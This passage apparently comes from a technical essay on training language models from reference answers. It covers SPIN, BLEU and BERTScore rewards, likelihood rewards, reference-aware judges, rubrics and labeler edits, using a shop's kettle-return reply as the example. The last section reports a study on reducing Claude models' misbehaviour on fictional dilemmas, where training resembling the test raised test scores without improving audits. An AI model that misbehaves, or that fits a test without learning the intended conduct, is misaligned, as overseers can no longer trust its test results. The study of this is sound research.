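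If $y$ is the reference, $y'$ the model's own answer and $\pi_t$ the model at the start of the round, SPIN minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right],\qquad \ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$$

This is the DPO loss with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. Chen and colleagues used 50,000 prompts from a dataset on which their 7-billion-parameter model had already trained. Over four rounds, the model's average score on six tests rose from 58.1 to 63.2, while two further passes of SFT over the full dataset added less than a point. After one round, it did about as well as with DPO on 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4. An OpenAI model wrote the dialogues in this dataset, although the paper describes the references as human.

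It is surprising that SPIN could get more from references that SFT had apparently exhausted, because a simplified form of SPIN is equivalent to SFT. Swamy and colleagues prove this for a version with a linear loss, $\ell(z)=-z$, in which the current policy writes the losing answers. With $\lambda=1$, the gradient of the loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\big]$$

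The policy $\pi_t$ has dropped out because it doesn't depend on the parameters in training. The first term is the SFT gradient. The second is zero, since probabilities always add up to one:

$$\sum_{y'}\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}=\nabla\sum_{y'}\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)=\nabla 1=0$$

On average, then, the losing answers contribute nothing to the update, which raises the probability of the return address exactly as much as imitation would. A pairwise loss can therefore keep a reference's content. Ordinary preference training loses the address because it replaces the employee's text with two of the model's own drafts.

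Chen and colleagues rejected the linear loss because it has no lower limit, so training could keep lowering the probability of the losing answers indefinitely. The logistic loss they chose flattens out once a pair is well separated. The expected gradient for the first update of each round is still the SFT gradient multiplied by $\lambda/2$, because every gap is zero at that point and the slope of $\ell$ is $-1/2$. The methods diverge only afterwards, as well-separated pairs start to count for less and the losing answers no longer come from the current policy.

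The result also depends on $\lambda$. Pan and colleagues' formula for the best DPO policy applies to each round, with the references as winners, the model's own answers as losers and $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. A perfectly optimised round therefore matches imitation at $\lambda=1$, but smaller values overshoot the references. If 60% of employees' replies offer the free label and 50% of the model's do, a round with $\lambda=0.5$ raises the model's share to 69%. The next round returns it to 50%, and it keeps alternating between the two. Chen and colleagues recommend a larger $\lambda$ for stability as the model approaches the references. They also acknowledge that the references limit how far the model can improve, since training stops when its answers have the same distribution as theirs.

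Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, found that SPIN became unstable near that ceiling. When the model's answer is identical to the reference, the two terms in the loss cancel and every policy scores equally well. Their alternative, T-SPIN, adds a second comparison, in which the model's latest answer beats one from the original model. It also removes $\pi_t$ from the loss, because in SPIN nearly half the samples had a higher reward but a lower probability. The table gives averages over ten tests for a model of the same family:

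| Training | Reference answers | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 38.6 |
| SFT, two passes | 50,000 | 40.7 |
| SPIN, best round | 50,000 | 41.1 |
| SPIN, fifth and last round | 50,000 | 40.6 |
| T-SPIN, last round | 50,000 | 43.5 |
| SFT | 200,000 | 42.0 |

When trained on the same references, SPIN matched SFT, as the linear theory would suggest. T-SPIN did better, but its extra comparison assumes that training has improved the model and adds no information about what the writers of the references wanted. Almost all the gain from SFT on the larger dataset came from two tests, on school mathematics and on following instructions, so the average scores are a poor measure of how much detail the model learned from the references.

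SPIN also keeps the faults of imitation, since it rewards the employee's choice of "send" over "return" along with the correct postcode.

### Scoring drafts by their similarity to the reference

A grading key lets the model keep its own wording. The simplest version measures how closely a draft resembles the reference. *BLEU*, a score from machine translation, is

$$\text{BLEU}=B\,(p_1p_2p_3p_4)^{1/4}$$

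where $p_n$ is the share of the draft's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and $B$ lowers the score of drafts that are shorter than the reference. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, compared BLEU with human choices between chatbot answers. With references from five language models, it agreed with people 74.2% of the time. A reward model with 8 billion parameters agreed 76.7% of the time, and always choosing the longer answer agreed 65.1% of the time.

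They then used BLEU as the reward in GRPO. They took 50,000 prompts with references, about half of them written by people, and trained on the 5,000 prompts where the model's own answers scored lowest. The comparison with SFT used the same prompts and references. The averages below cover four chat benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge:

| Model | Before | SFT | BLEU as reward | Reward model |
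|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

Training with BLEU, which scores outputs against the references, beat imitating the references with SFT for both Qwen models, but not for Llama. Random rewards barely changed the larger Qwen model's score and lowered the smaller one's, so the BLEU gains depend on the references. The larger Qwen model also answered more accurately on two of three sets of factual questions after training with BLEU than after SFT or training with the reward model.

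The strength in factual accuracy is surprising because BLEU gives all words equal weight. Suppose a 200-word kettle reply matches the reference except for one word in the middle. It scores 0.987 whether that word is a harmless synonym or the wrong house number. BLEU can reward a correct address, but a single wrong digit lowers the score only slightly. Ordinary differences in phrasing have a much larger effect. In one example from the paper, even the better of two answers scored 0.18, and the worse scored 0.10.

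The model also keeps habits that the references don't have. After training with BLEU, the smaller Qwen model began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!", although under 1% of the references do. Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a tendency left over from pretraining.

*Learning from Reference Answers* (2025) replaces word matching with BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words in context, so a synonym can count as a near match. The paper reports results comparable to earlier preference methods while using no preference data or reward model.

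### When a good answer differs from the reference

A similarity score treats the reference as the only right answer. Suppose 40% of the model's drafts resemble the employee's reply, another 40% are just as good but worded differently, and 20% are wrong. A similarity measure might give these groups scores of 1, 0.2 and 0.1. The average is 0.5, so their advantages in a policy-gradient method are 0.5, −0.3 and −0.4. Training then raises the probability of the first group and discourages the good alternatives almost as strongly as the wrong answers.

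Chang and colleagues looked for this kind of damage on creative tasks, where many answers are acceptable. The larger Qwen model scored 66.7 after training with BLEU, 67.2 with the reward model and 60.4 with SFT, so there was little sign of damage. BLEU matched human choices less well on mathematics, probably because the same result can be written in several ways.

Using more references reduces the risk, because a draft can match any of them. A model trained with five references per prompt did better than most of those trained with one. But the references have to be good. When a very small model wrote them, BLEU agreed with people only 60.9% of the time, less often than a rule that always picks the longer answer. References much longer than the answers also made the score less reliable.

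### The probability of the reference as a reward

Another kind of reward doesn't compare texts at all. The model writes out its reasoning $z$, and training then measures how probable the reference answer $a^*$ has become. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared several versions, including

$$R_{\text{prob}}=\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{log}}=\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)$$

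For short answers, the probability and log-probability rewards perform similarly. When always choosing the most probable token, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model solved 44.2% of a set of competition mathematics problems with the probability reward, 43.3% with the log-probability reward and 42.7% with an ordinary correctness check. SFT on the final answers, without any reasoning, reached only 14.4%.

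The two rewards behave differently on long answers. The employee's 200-bit kettle reply has a probability of $2^{-200}$. If some reasoning doubles that probability, the probability reward rises by less than $10^{-60}$, while the log-probability reward (in base 2) rises by one bit. Kwiatkowski and colleagues saw the same contrast when they trained the Llama model on mathematical proofs. They measured perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the reference a higher probability. Training with the probability reward left perplexity at 3.62, while training with the log-probability reward lowered it to 3.04, the same as SFT.

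The match with SFT isn't a coincidence. The gradient of the log-probability objective is the average of

$$R_{\text{log}}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)+\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)$$

The first term adjusts the reasoning, and the second is SFT on the reference. During training on proofs, the model's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting, which left little more than the SFT term. Adding a penalty for short reasoning prevented this but worsened performance. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that an earlier study outperformed SFT on long answers with a related reward, after training for about ten times as long.

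The log-probability reward preserves the return address because part of the training is imitation. It also reintroduces the 195 bits of wording. For long answers, the study reports only how probable the references became, so it doesn't show whether readers would prefer the resulting proofs.

### A judge that can see the reference

A language model used as a judge can recognise that two differently worded replies give the same address. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, measured how much a reference helps such judges. They gave 11 language models pairs of answers that people had already judged. On average, the models agreed with people 73.7% of the time without a reference, and 79.1% of the time with a reference from the stronger model GPT-4o and instructions on how to use it.

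Two earlier prompts that supplied a reference with little guidance reached only 74.0% and 74.8%. The weakest judge improved from 61.2% to 69.6%, while the strongest, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, went from 85.6% to 85.9%. Part of the benefit therefore comes from knowledge that GPT-4o has and the smaller judges lack.

Shi and colleagues then tested the same contrast in training. DeepSeek-V3, another strong model, wrote references for 60,000 prompts at a total cost of about $40. They trained two models on these with SFT. Each model next wrote five answers to every prompt and judged all ten possible pairs itself, either with or without the reference. DPO trained it to prefer its best answer to its worst. Other runs chose the pairs with word-matching or embedding scores, or with ArmoRM, a separately trained reward model. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are chat benchmarks with a GPT-4 model as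 judge:

| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| SFT on the references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| SFT, then DPO chosen by ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| SFT, then DPO chosen by BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| SFT, then DPO, judge without reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
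| SFT, then DPO, judge with reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| SFT, then DPO chosen by ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Showing the judge the reference added 2.3 to 5.6 points, even though the model had already trained on the same references. This was about as effective as collecting preference data to train a reward model. Skipping the references and applying DPO with ArmoRM directly to the original models scored lower than SFT on the references in three of the four columns.

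The benefit varied with the references. When GPT-4o mini wrote them for the Llama model, showing them to the judge added 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard. The benefit was largest for code and mathematics. For Qwen, it was smaller on creative tasks.

A judge can still penalise good alternatives. Shi and colleagues instruct it to discourage content that goes beyond the reference. That suits the shop if the extra content is a sales pitch, but not if it is a useful warning to empty the kettle before posting it. The pairs also consist of the model's own drafts, so the model has to learn the address during the preceding SFT.

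### Turning a reference into a checklist

A checklist, or *rubric*, states what to look for so that a judge doesn't have to infer it from one example. As Shi and colleagues describe, recent work uses reference answers to construct rubrics, which then supply rewards for reinforcement learning. The conversion involves choices that the reference doesn't settle:

| In the employee's reply | Possible checklist item | What happens in the conversion |
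|---|---|---|
| The 30-day limit | States that returns close after 30 days | Survives |
| A request for the receipt | Asks for the receipt | Survives |
| The full return address | Gives the return address | Only the topic survives, unless the item quotes the address |
| The free postage label | Offers a free label | Survives, but an optional courtesy may become a requirement |
| No sales pitch | Doesn't promote other products | The writer has to guess that the omission was deliberate |
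| An opening apology and the order of the points | None | Disappears |
| Nothing | Stays under 120 words | The writer adds it |
| Nothing | The address counts for twice as much as the receipt | The writer adds it |

Leaving the reference's wording out of the checklist removes most of the irrelevant information and lets differently phrased replies score equally well. Weights on the checklist items can also add information the reference lacked about which mistakes matter most. If someone at the shop sets the weights, they provide new information about what the shop wants. If a language model derives the whole checklist, including the weights, from the employee's reply, anything it adds reflects what it has learned about shops in general.

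Omissions are especially hard to convert into a reward or preference. The kettle reply leaves out a sales pitch, but also the shop's opening hours, its repair service and the weather. Nothing in the text shows which of these would have been unwelcome. A second employee's reply that mentions the repair service would at least show that leaving it out wasn't a rule.

A checklist also gives a more informative reward than a single test of whether everything is right. Suppose all 32 combinations of the five kettle features are equally likely to be the target. A draft then has a one-in-32 chance of matching completely, so a pass-or-fail result gives 0.20 bits of information about the target. The number of correct features gives 2.2 bits, and five separate marks give all 5. Adding the marks into one score discards over half the information. It also makes a wrong address look no worse than a missing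 request for the receipt, unless the address has more weight.

### Asking for more than a verdict

Labelers can also supply some of this detail when they compare drafts. Suppose draft A has the right address and a sales pitch, while draft B has an old address and no pitch. A labeler who picks A is judging that its faults matter less overall than B's, but the model may learn from that choice to include sales pitches.

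A strength rating records how much better A is than B. An eight-grade scale can hold up to three bits, and a stated payment can hold more, but neither records why A is better. If the labeler marks the pitch in A and the old address in B as faults, the model can learn about both features from one pair. A written reason can also cover cases outside the pair, such as "never advertise to someone with a complaint". The standard losses for reward models and DPO can't use a reason directly, so a developer needs another step, such as giving the reason to a judge or asking a model to rewrite the draft to follow it.

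An edit contains the most detail. If the labeler deletes the pitch from A, the result is a complete reference answer, mostly in the model's own words. If the labeler corrects the address in B, the result contains the postcode, which no verdict could supply.

The argument about linear SPIN also shows why edits are an efficient form of reference. If labelers left every draft from the current policy unchanged, SFT on those drafts would have an expected gradient of zero, so any systematic change to the model comes from the corrections. When an employee instead writes a reply from scratch, training on it also moves the model towards the employee's phrasing.

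Pairing an edit with the original draft can help further, because much of their shared text cancels in the loss. This may partly explain why rewrites helped CH-Wang and colleagues' model only when paired with the originals. A model wrote those rewrites, so they could correct only errors that it was able to fix. To correct a wrong address, for example, the labeler would have to type the right one.

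### Training on written principles

The shop can also write down its reasons instead of giving examples. It might write that a customer with a faulty product should get everything they need for the return in one message, and that the shop shouldn't try to sell to someone who is complaining. These principles cover toasters and late deliveries as well as kettles. They also explain why the sales pitch is left out, which a reference answer can't do. Principles inferred from existing verdicts are less dependable because they can miss rare requirements or turn a labeler's bias into a rule.

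In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared training older Claude models on reasons and principles with training them on examples. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits.

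One explanation is that cases resembling the test are consistent with both a narrow rule and the intended one, just as a model couldn't learn that a king's value might change from card games that always counted it as 10. Advice and explanations cover more situations and may rule out the narrow rule. But advice on dilemmas differs from test-like cases in other ways besides its use of reasons, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons.

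These experiments also concern general conduct, where a good principle can settle many cases. A model can learn from a principle such as "give the customer everything needed for the return" that its reply should include an address, but it still has to get the actual address from a document or a reference answer.
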